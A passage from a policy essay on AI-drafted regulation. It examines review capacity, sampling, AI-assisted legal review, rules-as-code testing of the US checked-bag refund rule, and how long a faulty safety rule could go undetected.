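In DOGE's defence, the slides repeatedly describe agency staff as making all the decisions, and lawyers were to review and rewrite the documents before they went to the White House. But according to the guide, attorneys would join some discussions of staff's changes "when they are available", which suggests that lawyers were scarce.

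### Sorting drafts by risk

An office that cannot review everything thoroughly can sort its drafts into risk tiers and spend most of its time on the riskiest ones. Suppose 30 of the 40 drafts in the earlier example are routine. If each of those gets four hours, the other ten can have 48 hours each, close to the full 60. The federal government already does something similar, since OIRA reviews only the rules it considers significant.

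The hard part is deciding whether a draft is routine before anyone has read it closely. Most people would have put Kingsland's backflow ordinance in the lowest tier, where reviewers would have been even less likely to notice the mistaken annual fee. Sorting errors can also do harm, because a dangerous draft in the routine pile gets less attention than it would have if the office had treated all drafts alike.

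HUD's guide also sorted deletions. It told reviewers to recommend an ordinary proposal, with public comments, if a deletion might be controversial or have a large impact. They could choose a direct final rule, which skips the proposal, for changes that were unlikely to draw serious objections. But expected objections are a poor measure of harm when the people affected are tenants who have never heard of the Federal Register. Sorting rules by what they do would be safer. Any rule that changes a safety limit, a fine or who qualifies for help would go to the top tier, even if it looks routine.

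Some software developers already use AI to decide where to focus. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 25% used it to choose which changes to concentrate on within a piece of work, and 13% to choose between pieces of work. An agency could do the same with drafts, but a hazard that the model didn't recognise would then be in text that people barely read.

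### Checking a sample

Checking a sample works well when there are thousands of similar items and no single one matters much. Consult, a UK government tool, finds the common themes in people's answers to each question in a public consultation, then labels every answer with the themes it contains. In 2025, the Independent Water Commission used it while reviewing how England and Wales regulate their water industry. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. That is at most 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all.

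The Independent Water Commission (2025) compared the Consult tool's output with the work of two groups of expert reviewers on a sample. Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The 83% somewhat overstates Consult's agreement with the experts, since it could match either group. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

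By checking 400 randomly chosen answers, reviewers can estimate the share with wrong labels to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The margin is practically the same whether there are 5,000 answers in total or 5 million. Individual mistakes matter less because the Commission wanted to know which concerns were common, and a few hundred wrong labels will rarely change that.

In a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as fillers, six experts checked every answer. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) found that the experts took a median of 23 seconds per answer and left the labels on 60% of answers unchanged. Their changes to the rest usually moved themes by less than one place in the rankings. At that rate, checking the water responses would have taken about 320 hours instead of 22. The Scottish reviewers wanted to move to checking only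 a share of the answers, but they needed more confidence in the tool first.

Consult was much weaker on omissions. Reviewers could mark an answer "Other" if it gave a reason that wasn't on the list of themes. They used this label 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. Some of the difference came from reviewers' mistakes, and Consult's original, longer list had included most of the missing themes. Still, the tool seldom detected gaps in its list. A missing theme is especially risky for a US agency, which has to answer a significant objection even if only one person raises it.

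The people running these projects seem to have focused their limited staff time where it was most useful. Most of the 50,114 responses to the Water Commission came through four organised campaigns, so policy experts individually read the long submissions from regulators, water companies and campaign groups, which were most likely to contain something new. When the UK's transport department built a consultation tool, it concentrated its "scarce human resources" on the quality of the themes, according to Computer Weekly. This makes sense because a missing theme can affect hundreds of answers, compared with one for a wrong label.

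None of this applies to a single binding text. An average is useful for describing public opinion, but people have to comply with the specific sections of a regulation that apply to them. If one section of a 200-section regulation contains a disastrous mistake, a reviewer who checks a random 10% of the sections has a 90% chance of missing it, and the quality of the other 199 sections does not help the people bound by the bad one.

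An agency could still use sampling to check the quality of its reviews. A second lawyer might recheck 60 of HUD's 1,083 decisions from scratch. If the lawyer found no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, or about 54 bad decisions in all. This estimate uses a statistical rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of items checked. The audit would be worth doing mainly because finding five mistakes in the 60 would be a good reason to stop.

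### Giving reviewers AI help

The best experiment on AI-assisted legal review comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, which was already overwhelmed. Its staff receive up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases alone. A default judgment lets one side win without a trial when the other doesn't respond to the lawsuit. Staff lawyers spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. Usually no opponent is there to point out mistakes.

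Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late, 10% had errors that should have reduced the amount owed, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none, although six had major defects. The audit can't prove that the court missed these problems for lack of time, but the researchers' own assistants needed an average of 14 minutes a case to apply the same requirements.

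The team then built an assistant using GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages, extracts quotations, confirms that they appear in the file, and then recommends whether the case passes. The reviewer can click through to the highlighted passage. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement (about 94%, compared with 88% without it). The gains were largest when students had to search many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment.

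This is encouraging because the students became both faster and more accurate. They also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. The evidence on missed defects is weaker than the headline figures suggest, because only 11 cases had major defects. Unaided students rejected 73% of these and assisted students rejected 82%, a difference of one case. The more striking result is that unaided students did far better than the court had. Those students had training, a checklist and up to ten minutes a case, and an agency could give its reviewers all three without buying any software.

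The time saving is also small compared with the growth in drafts that agencies might face. A reviewer who takes 25.9% less time can review about 35% more in the same hours, whereas DOGE promised 15 times as much output in its slides. Better assistants might narrow that gap. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court that should show whether reviewers become more careless as they get used to the tool.

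An assistant can also help more with reviewing a default judgment than with reviewing a new regulation, because the court's requirements are fixed and the evidence for each one is somewhere in the file. It could similarly help an agency lawyer confirm that a draft's legal citations support it, but it would be much less help in finding omissions.

Using similar models to write and check a draft creates a further problem. Suppose a person and an AI checker each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 16% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 40% do. A checker that shares the drafting model's gaps may be even worse, because the person could stop looking for errors once it approves the draft. Agencies should therefore test a checker on the errors their reviewers miss, since its overall score is a poor measure of how much it adds.

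### The evidence from software

Programmers faced large numbers of AI drafts before lawyers did, and their experience is the best evidence that lighter review might be tolerable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, the number per active developer had risen from 21 a month to 44. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

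Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. By these figures, people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but about nine times as many went through with no human review.

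If machine-written rules behaved like this company's code, an agency could double its output and review a smaller share closely without an obvious drop in quality. That is a serious point in favour of fast drafting. But the number of reversals per developer still rose about 1.4-fold, because the share reversed held steady while the total grew, as the formula for errors in force predicts. He and colleagues also warn that counting reversals and quick fixes misses many defects, and that they cannot rule out a loss of quality. They studied one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

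Review has also become thinner at other organisations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, an October 2026 paper, covers code from 224 organisations. It reports that by June 2026, human reviewers made only 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had made on code in early 2024. For code without traceable AI use, the figure was 46%. Reviewers may have had less to object to, but because comments fell on both kinds of code, the results suggest that a large volume of machine drafts could also reduce the attention that human drafts get.

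The company's good result is harder to repeat with law than with code. A developer can run automated tests before releasing a program and catch many faults within minutes. If a fault gets through, the developer can often restore the previous version the same day. A federal agency generally has to write a new regulation to overturn an old one, which typically takes a year, according to Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump’s deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls*. Even then, businesses do not get back the money they spent complying with the overturned regulation.

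This also makes reversals a poor measure of quality in law. Developers can easily undo a bad change, so a low rate of reversals is some evidence that their changes are good. An agency might leave a bad rule in force for years because replacing it is too much work. The difference is smaller for city ordinances. Kingsland's council could rescind its data centre ordinance within months, without anything like the federal process.

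He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. An agency that adopts machine drafting could do the same by recording how many hours people spend on each draft and how often they make a substantive change. If output doubled while hours per draft halved, managers would at least know that they had chosen more drafts over closer review of each one.

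## What can be checked before a rule takes effect?

Reviewers usually read a draft from start to finish, a method that is weak at finding omissions. Officials can also use other methods, from looking up a citation to trying the rule on real people. A US regulation on late luggage shows what each method can establish.

In 2016, Congress told the Transportation Department to make airlines refund the checked-bag fee if they fail to deliver a bag "not later than 12 hours after the arrival of a domestic flight" (quoted in The Gate's *Was Your Baggage Fee Refunded When Your Checked Bag Was Delayed?*). Congress gave the department one year to issue the regulation. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2024), the department asked for early comments in October 2016 and proposed a rule in July 2021. It published the final rule in April 2024.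 All this happened before the department planned to draft rules with Gemini, so the difficulties below are not unique to AI drafts.

### Tracing sources and cross-references

The most basic check is to trace every citation and figure to its source and confirm that the passage supports the sentence and is still in force. This catches invented cases and wrong numbers, and it would have caught a flaw in the 2021 proposal. The proposal let an airline stop the 12-hour clock by telling the passenger that the bag was ready at the airport, but the statute requires the airline to deliver the bag to the passenger. Anyone comparing the two texts word by word could have noticed this in 2021. In the final rule's preamble (Federal Register, 2024), the department cited a dictionary to conclude that notifying the passenger does not count as delivering the bag, and it dropped the option.

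Tracing a draft's claims to their sources can't find a study that the draft never cites or show that a correctly copied figure is a good estimate. Software can do most of the looking up, but people still have to judge whether each source supports the claim, a task on which the AI citation checkers described earlier were unreliable.

Checking cross-references is more mechanical. Software follows each reference, flags any whose target does not exist, and compares the draft's terms with official lists. It would have found the reference in Kingsland's ordinance to a zoning district the city did not have. The check takes so little effort that an office has little excuse for skipping it.

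Conflicts with existing law are harder to find because two provisions can clash without sharing any words. *RegDivergence-101* (2026), a test of software that compares life-science regulations from different jurisdictions, includes a simple checker that looks for clues such as "must" in one text and "may" in the other, or different numerical limits. It could catch a 12-hour deadline that another regulation sets at 15 hours, but it would probably miss a difference in what "arrival" means. Under the baggage rule, the clock starts when passengers can leave the plane. In another of the department's regulations, copied in LegalFix's *§ 244.1*, an aircraft arrives when the pilot sets the parking brake. A lawyer has to decide whether these definitions conflict, which depends on how far each one applies.

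Language models can search more widely, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Policy Central* (2026), a paper on contradictions in police manuals, cites research in which current models failed to detect conflicts between clinical guidelines. In an older test, reported in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o overlooked an ambiguity in the US tax code until the researchers told it which phrase to examine, and a reviewer who already knew the phrase would have little need for the model.

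*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), which describes a system for auditing Greek legislation, warns that the model may raise a false alarm by mistaking an article that delays a law's start for a contradiction of the law. The model is also likely to miss circular references between two documents. A lawyer therefore has to spend time checking each alarm and, for an important rule, search for conflicts that the software did not flag.

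### Comparing independent drafts

An office can also look for gaps by having the same rule written twice. Two people, or a person and a model, work from the same policy instructions without seeing each other's text, and a colleague compares the results. Each difference in substance comes from either one drafter's mistake or a question the instructions left open.

The Jersey Legislative Drafting Office, which writes the island's laws, found ChatGPT useful for something similar. In the office's 2023 and 2024 experiments with a law on commercial baking, ChatGPT suggested provisions that a drafter might not have thought of. The office judged ChatGPT's own drafting "nowhere near rigorous enough for workable legislation". That judgment may be out of date, and ChatGPT's suggestions should have improved since then.

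Prose drafts are hard to compare because people can word the same rule in many ways. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compared rules as logic instead. They asked nine language models to turn each of ten provisions of EU law into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. A model then matched conditions with the same meaning. A solver, a program that searches through combinations of answers, found cases where two trees led to different outcomes. A model wrote up selected cases as short stories that a lawyer could judge.

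One story concerned police software that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' versions of the EU's AI Act prohibited it and four allowed it. The models had read an ambiguous exception for law enforcement differently, and the European Commission and civil-society groups also disagree about it. Another story, about a gym membership, exposed a plain error by one model, which had required two conditions where either was enough.

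The solver found both disagreements, but a lawyer had to determine which was a mistake and which was a real legal dispute. Comparison also misses errors that the drafts share. In the gym example, two versions contained the same misreading of the law, and Vernie and Grabmair found it only by looking at the logic themselves. Since models often make similar mistakes, a person's draft is probably a better comparison than a second model's.

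The idea is older than language models. *Catala* (2021), which introduced a programming language for law, describes how its developers encoded the whole calculation of French family benefits. They found a discrepancy when they compared their program with a separate one written for OpenFisca, a platform for modelling taxes and benefits.

### The baggage rule as a program

Whoever encodes a rule as a program has to decide what happens in every case the program covers. Governments call this practice "rules as code". According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began it in 2018, the same year Denmark started requiring new legislation to be "digital-ready". The French tax administration has since used the programming language Catala for parts of its tax law, and New South Wales encoded a regulation on community gaming and used the code to build a compliance tool. Encoding works as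 a check on the draft only if officials do it while they can still change the text.

Suppose that a model drafts this rule: "Airlines must refund the checked-bag fee for bags delayed more than 12 hours on domestic flights." As a condition, it becomes

refund = domestic AND (end − start > 12 hours)

where *start* is the time the delay begins and *end* is the time it stops. The draft defines neither. Four test cases show how much that matters.

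| Test | Facts | Possible results | What a wrong answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 12 hours | The delay is 12 hours to the minute | No refund with ">"; refund with "≥" | A coding slip |
| Connecting flight | The first flight lands at 9 a.m. and the last at 3 p.m.; the passenger gets the bag at 1 a.m. | 16 hours from the first landing: refund. 10 hours from the last: no refund | A missing policy choice |
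| Delivered but not collected | The bag reaches the airport, and the passenger gets a text, after 10 hours; the passenger collects it after 14 | Clock stops at the text: no refund. At collection: refund | A missing policy choice |
| Unstated start | The passenger lands at 10 p.m., reports the loss at 9 a.m. and gets the bag at 6 p.m. | 20 hours from landing: refund. 9 hours from the report: no refund | A missing policy choice |

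In the test with a bag that takes exactly 12 hours, the text is clear that no refund is due, because 12 hours is not "more than 12 hours." The statute leads to the same result, because the bag arrives "not later than 12 hours" after the flight. If the program pays a refund, the programmer has typed the wrong symbol and can correct it without consulting anyone.

The programmer can't correct the connecting-flight result in the same way, because the draft doesn't specify which landing counts. The statute refers only to "a domestic flight". The department chose the last flight segment, in a definition reproduced by CustomsMobile, and applied the time limits to whole itineraries. A passenger who flies from Paris to New York and on to Cleveland ends with a domestic flight, but the itinerary is international. The airline therefore has 15 or 30 hours, depending on the length of the international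 flight. A program that checked only the last flight would be consistent with the one-line draft but would wrongly apply the domestic time limit to this passenger's refund.

The department changed its mind about the uncollected bag. Under the 2021 proposal, the text message would have stopped the clock, so the airline would have kept the fee. Consumer groups objected that airlines would choose this option and do as little as possible. Under the final rule, the clock runs until the passenger picks up the bag or the airline takes it to an agreed place, such as a hotel, even if the passenger is out. A passenger could leave a bag at the airport on purpose to get a refund, but the department answered that an airline worried about this can deliver the bag instead. Running the program would not have produced that answer, though the test could have prompted someone to ask the question.

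When a rule doesn't say when the clock starts, the gap is the easiest one to overlook, because the programmer has to enter some start time for the program to run. Airlines told the department that they often do not know a bag is missing until the passenger files a report. A traveller replied that someone who lands at 10 p.m. might not file one until 9 the next morning. In the table's example, that passenger would lose the refund if the clock started with the report. The department started it when passengers can leave the last plane. The word "arrival" is too vague for a close case. If the pilot sets the brake at 10 p.m. and the doors open at 10.20, a bag handed over at 10.10 the next morning is late if the clock starts when the brake is set, but on time if it starts when the doors open.

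A programmer who picks the time of the report has made a policy decision that may deny thousands of passengers their refunds. The program will pass every test written on the same assumption. To prevent this, policy staff should write the expected answers before they see the program.

Tests should also cover dates. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that legal programs must apply a provision as it stood on a particular day. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024), airlines had to comply with the baggage requirement from 28 October 2024. One test should therefore use a flight that landed late on 27 October and a bag that arrived the next afternoon.

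### Wrong programs that look right

A model can translate a rule into a program within minutes, which makes this kind of testing practical for many more rules. But the translation can contain errors that a quick check will not reveal. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave ChatGPT four norms in English and asked for Wolfram Language code. Wiles accepted the results as correct, then found while preparing the paper that three of the four were wrong.

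One norm was that people who are not wearing a tie, or who are blond, ought to leave the room. ChatGPT's program gave the same result for everyone, that they ought to leave. This was correct in three of its four tests, so most of the results looked right. The fourth test was Alice, who wore a tie and was not blond, and neither Wiles nor ChatGPT noticed that her result was wrong.

Another norm obliged a secretary to write down any task that a manager had to do. ChatGPT added a test involving Dave and noted that there should be no obligation because he was not a manager. Its program imposed the obligation anyway, and the contradiction went unnoticed. The remaining error involved a norm requiring a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The program measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so it would have treated a satellite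 400 kilometres directly above the station as zero kilometres away.

This small study used one session, one judge and a version of ChatGPT from January 2024, so it provides little evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. It is still useful for showing how they get past a motivated reviewer. The dangerous programs ran and produced answers that looked sensible. ChatGPT also used a function that did not exist, but that error was easy to catch because the code would not run.

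Tests have to include cases that meet each condition in a rule and cases that don't. A baggage program that always paid a refund would pass a hundred tests if all the bags were late. The tests can also be wrong. In another example, about a robot guard dog, Wiles's rules gave the right answers but faulty tests reported failures. That mistake wastes time, but a faulty test that passes a bad rule could leave people with the wrong legal duties.

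Newer models do much better, at least on tax forms. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models turn US federal tax forms and their instructions into programs. They ran each program on completed returns, told the model which lines came out wrong, and had it rewrite those lines. They then tested the finished programs on separate returns written by accountants. GPT-6's programs got every line of every test return right. When the same model calculated the returns without writing a program, it got at most 66% of them right.

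A perfect score still left part of the program untested, because the test returns exercised about 73% of its branches, the alternative paths that depend on facts such as whether a taxpayer is widowed. Han and colleagues then took 50 lines written by Claude Opus 5.5 and had an AI tool try to prove that each matched a human-written reference program for every possible input. The tool proved 43 and found counterexamples for the other seven. Six of these were the model's errors, and the seventh was an error in the human-written reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the instructions specified $200,000.

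Tax forms are much easier to encode than most regulations because officials have already made the policy choices and broken the law into steps for ordinary taxpayers. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, started from the law itself, using Dutch rules on construction and the environment. The Dutch government had already built programs by hand to answer citizens' questions, such as whether they need a permit. Graus asked GPT-5.1 to write equivalents and tested 58 of them. On average, they matched the official programs' answers in only 51% to 53% of cases, even though GPT-5.1 had the official programs' lists of inputs and outputs.

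The results could probably be better now, since Graus used GPT-5.1, an older model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The finding that a program can look right and behave wrongly is more likely to hold. A program for wind-turbine noise closely resembled the official one in structure but gave the same result in only 30% of cases, while one for alarm systems looked quite different and gave the same result every time. A reviewer who finds a program's logic familiar therefore knows little about whether it is correct until someone runs it.

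The Jersey office is taking a more gradual approach. It wants a tool that would help human drafters mark up the logical structure of a draft, including definitions, offences and chains of "if", "and" and "or". A conventional program could then reason from the marked-up law, while a language model handled the conversation with the user. The office calls this an "AI and reasoner sandwich". The markup could itself be a useful check, because a drafter who must specify what an "or" connects may discover that the sentence is ambiguous.

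### Proof in mathematics and in law

Running test cases can show that a program is wrong, but unlike a proof, it can't show that the program is right in the cases nobody ran. Mathematicians now routinely use software such as Lean to check every step of a proof, including proofs written by AI. People might hope to use the same software to settle whether a machine-drafted rule is correct.

Even in mathematics, Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, so somebody must confirm that the statement has the intended meaning. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI systems preserved the meaning of 227 university-level statements when translating them into Lean. One system, built on GPT-5.2, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but only 57.7% passed a check by two AI judges for faithfulness to the original. Human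 reviewers confirmed that most of the valid but rejected translations contained real errors. Such errors were rare with the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A further AI review attributed only four of 54 rejections to mistakes in the translation.

Better models are closing this gap in mathematics, but they can't close it in law, where the problem is often that no agreed meaning exists. Mathematicians agree on what a continuous function is, so a translation of a theorem about one is either faithful or not. Congress had not specified when a baggage delay starts, and airlines and passengers disagreed about it, so even a better model would have had no agreed meaning to translate.

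The baggage rule shows that a proof would settle little by itself. A programmer could prove that a program pays a refund exactly when the bag arrives more than 12 hours after the passenger's report. Even with a flawless proof, the passenger who landed at 10 p.m. would still get nothing. The proof can't show whether the 12 hours should start at the report or at the landing. Policy staff, legislators and the public have to settle that by arguing about fairness and cost.

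Proof is still valuable for narrower questions. It can show that a program matches a formal statement for every input, as it did for most of the tax lines. It could also show that no trip falls under both the domestic and the international limit, or that every late bag gets an answer. Proof is a stronger form of verification, but someone still has to validate the rule by checking whether it does what its makers want.

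Some legal terms are vague on purpose. Wiles gives "reasonable" and "good faith" as examples. The baggage rule requires the airline that flew the last leg to promptly tell the airline that collected the fee about a late bag, and the department judges promptness from all the circumstances. To formalize this, a programmer would have to choose a time limit, perhaps 24 hours. A fixed limit would change the rule and might be unfair to a small airline during a storm.

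Legislators could avoid translation by enacting the formal version as the law. Wiles considers this rigorous but points out that few people are fluent in both law and logic. Wiles thinks "no lawyer will ever write" the full formula for the sentence about ties and blond hair. Most legislators would have to rely on an English explanation of what they were voting on, so someone would still have to check whether the English matched the formula.

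### Replaying a past rulemaking

An agency can also test the drafting tool itself by giving it the proposal and public comments from a finished rulemaking, asking for a final rule, and comparing the result with the rule the agency issued. Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulation*, did this for the baggage rule with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's draft started the clock at the passenger's report, let a notice stop it, and gave airlines 18 hours on domestic flights. All these changes favoured airlines, which had sent 14 of the roughly 29 comments, while consumer groups had sent four. When Raso supplied only four comments, two from each side, the draft came much closer to the department's rule.

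This suggests that the model was counting comments when it should have been weighing their arguments. Checking the draft's citations would not have revealed this error. The model is old, and one replay can't establish a general tendency, but an agency could repeat the replay on 20 past rules whenever it changes models, preferably recent rules that the new model is unlikely to have seen in training.

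The department's rule was one defensible answer, so a model's draft that differs from it is not necessarily wrong. An expert has to decide whether the model found a better solution or missed the point. A replay also can't replace checking the next draft, which may depend on facts that no past rule involved.

### Estimating the effects

In an impact analysis, economists estimate what a rule would cost, whom it would help and how people would respond. If the rule exists as a program, they can also run past records through it. Suppose airlines have records of 100,000 late bags, and 8,000 of those bags reached the airport in time but stayed there past the 12-hour limit. The final rule would produce 8,000 more refunds than the 2021 proposal, or $280,000 at $35 each. (These figures are invented.) This kind of test can show that a rule would cost far more than its drafters thought, or that it would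 hardly ever apply.

The calculation assumes that airlines will behave as before. When such estimates are wrong, this assumption is usually the reason. Airlines might hire couriers to avoid the refunds. They might also stop hurrying once they had missed the deadline and lost the fee. According to Raso, the department worried about this when it rejected the shorter deadlines that consumer groups wanted. A simulation can include such reactions, but analysts have to think of them and find evidence for how strong they would be. A model might list reactions that the analysts missed, though it can't supply evidence that nobody has collected.

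Simulation works best where a rule applies arithmetic to known facts. The Catala program for French family benefits runs an online simulator, and officials could use a similar program to see which families would lose money under an amendment. Simulation would be much less informative for a new safety standard, because the important facts include accidents that have not happened.

### Comments, pilots and delayed dates

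People affected by a rule know things that are not in any file. Virgin Atlantic told the department that the airline selling a trip has the passenger's payment details but may not know where the bag is, while the airline flying the last leg knows about the bag but may not have those details. The department responded by requiring the last airline to pass on the information about the bag. Its proposal would also have required some passengers to report a missing bag to one airline and then notify another. ASTA, which represents travel agents, objected that this would burden and confuse people, and the department decided that one report was enough.

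Comments like these reveal practical omissions that a lawyer could not find by reading statutes, but staff have to read the comments closely to find them. The comments do not reveal problems that affect people who do not comment. The baggage proposal drew about 29 comments, compared with roughly 5,300 for a related proposal on cancelled flights.

A pilot tests the rule on a small scale. The department could, for example, ask a few airlines to follow it at three airports for six months. This might reveal that baggage staff do not record when passengers collect their bags, so nobody can calculate the delay. But a six-month trial could easily miss a Christmas snowstorm, and airlines that volunteer may be better organised than the rest. Pilots are even less informative for rules against rare disasters, because officials would expect no explosions during the trial whether or not the rule worked.

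A delayed effective date gives everyone time to prepare. Airlines had about six months between publication of the final baggage rule and the day they had to comply. During that time, companies write software and procedures, so their staff are likely to notice if the rule doesn't say when a time limit starts. The delay helps the agency only if staff report the problem and someone at the agency can still fix it. An agency can clarify some points in guidance, but changing the binding text may require a new rulemaking.

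An agency can also postpone the date a rule takes effect. In October 2026, the Transportation Department postponed a change that would narrow airlines' responsibility for some cancellations and delays. The change was due to take effect on 19 October and is now delayed until next year (Vasile, 2026, *DOT Delays Rule Change Governing Airline Responsibility for Flight Disruptions*). Passengers keep their existing protections during the delay.

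An agency could make better use of both the comments and the waiting period by publishing its test cases with the proposed rule. Few travellers will read a legal definition of a significantly delayed bag, and fewer will read a program, but many could read a test case such as "lands at 10 p.m., reports the bag at 9 a.m., gets it at 6 p.m.: no refund" and tell the department that it had measured the delay from the wrong time.

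## Is harm after a rule takes effect an acceptable test of it?

Some faults survive public comment, pilots and a delayed effective date, and appear only when people have to obey the rule. Every government therefore relies to some extent on correcting rules later. Critics of fast machine drafting object to agencies planning on this, by issuing rules quickly and then fixing the ones that cause trouble.

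Critics infer from the general counsel's remarks about "good enough" rules and "flooding the zone" that the Transportation Department would use accidents to find its bad rules. None of the officials quoted by ProPublica proposed this. The inference is still fair about effects, if not about intentions, because a department that spends less time looking for errors will leave more of them for the public to find.

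### What the critics object to

Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, told ProPublica that using Gemini this way was like having a high-school intern write the rules. Horton said the department's leaders wanted to "go fast and break things", but that "going fast and breaking things means people are going to get hurt". Horton left before the plan began, so this was the judgement of a well-informed outsider.

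Jordan Ascher argues in Tech Policy Press that courts could strike down policies a careless agency hurried to issue. Ascher advises advocates to comb the department's new rules for factual and legal errors. This extra check could find a fault before anyone is hurt, but advocates would be looking for errors that win lawsuits, which may not be the errors that cause accidents.

Elizabeth Skerry takes the strictest position in a memo for Public Citizen, writing, "When lives are on the line, experimentation is not innovation", and calling it reckless and unethical. Taken literally, this is too strong, because any new safety rule is partly an experiment, whoever wrote it. Doctors also run experiments when lives are at stake, but they ask the patients first, watch them closely and stop if the treatment is doing harm.

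The comparison helps to separate several objections, including one about consent. A family living beside a gas pipeline never agreed to test a new inspection interval, while the agency and the pipeline company get most of the benefit from a quicker rule. Still, nobody consents individually to any regulation, and voters authorise governments to take some risks for them. The objection is strongest when an agency hides the risk, for example by not saying that a model wrote the rule and that staff had two days to check it.

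Another objection is that some harm is permanent. An airline that wrongly kept a $35 baggage fee can refund it, but correcting a pipeline rule after an explosion doesn't help the people who were killed.

People also spend money complying with a mistaken rule before the department corrects it. If the rule requires a $40,000 part on each of 5,000 trucks, the owners may spend $200 million by then. The firms that obeyed first lose the most, so they may wait to see whether the next rule lasts, even if it is a good one.

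Such disruption can also make a fault harder to remove. A court that finds a rule unlawful can cancel it, or leave it in force and send it back to the agency. Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, warns that cancelling every benefit decision made by a flawed AI system could leave millions of people in limbo. Judges face a similar choice with regulations, so people may remain subject to a faulty rule long after the fault has been proved.

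Finally, nobody may ever connect the harm to the clause that caused it. If a badly worded form wastes 20 minutes for each of 100,000 people, the public loses about 33,000 hours, but no one person has much reason to complain. Serious accidents get far more attention, but it can still take years to trace them to a bad rule.

### How long a bad safety rule could go unnoticed

Suppose serious accidents of some kind average two a year, and a faulty rule raises the average to three. The number varies by chance, so one year's count is weak evidence of whether the rule is faulty. Under the old average, there is a 32% chance of three or more accidents in a year. Under the faulty rule, there is a 42% chance of two or fewer, which would look normal.

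A statistician might ask for a test that wrongly blames a sound rule no more than 5% of the time and catches a faulty one 80% of the time. (The second figure is the test's power. The test is one-sided, meaning that it looks only for an increase.) If the accidents are independent of each other, the number of years needed is approximately

T = [(z₁√λ₀ + z₂√λ₁) / (λ₁ − λ₀)]²

Here λ₀ is the old yearly average, λ₁ is the average under the faulty rule, and z₁ and z₂ are standard values for the 5% and 80% requirements, 1.645 and 0.842. The top of the fraction reflects how much accident counts vary by chance, and the bottom is the increase that the test has to find. With averages of two and three,

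T = [(1.645 × 1.414 + 0.842 × 1.732) / 1]² ≈ 14 years

By then the faulty rule would have caused about 14 extra accidents, and the test would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the fault. This result depends heavily on how common the harm is and how much the rule increases it.

| Old yearly average | Average under the faulty rule | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | About 320 years |
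| 2 | 3 | About 14 years |
| 2 | 4 | About 4 years |
| 20 | 30 | About 17 months |
| 200 | 300 | About 7 weeks |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the agency knows the old average exactly. If it had to estimate that average, it would need about 31 years of data from before the rule and another 31 from after it to tell two accidents a year from three. Traffic and technology would change over that time. If the agency had also rewritten 20 related rules, it could not tell from the accident count which one was at fault.

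An agency does not have to wait for this much evidence. If it accepted a 20% chance of blaming a sound rule, seven years would be enough. A single explosion might also be enough to condemn the rule, if a pipe burst at a weld that the new rule no longer required anyone to inspect. Single accidents are less informative when a rule raises a risk slightly everywhere, for example by leaving truck drivers a little more tired.

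Near misses also provide quicker evidence. If there are ten near misses for every accident and the faulty rule increases both by half, the agency could find the problem in about 17 months, but companies would have to report near misses honestly.

Harm after a rule takes effect is a reasonable test of a rule on baggage fees, where mistakes are frequent, small and easy to record, but a very poor test of the many Transportation Department rules meant to prevent rare disasters.

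### Paying for harm or preventing it

Economists have studied a similar choice for decades. A government can make people pay for the accidents they cause (liability) or require precautions in advance (regulation). In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compares the two by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell finds it broadly sensible that governments usually leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and constrain major hazards to health and the environment in advance.

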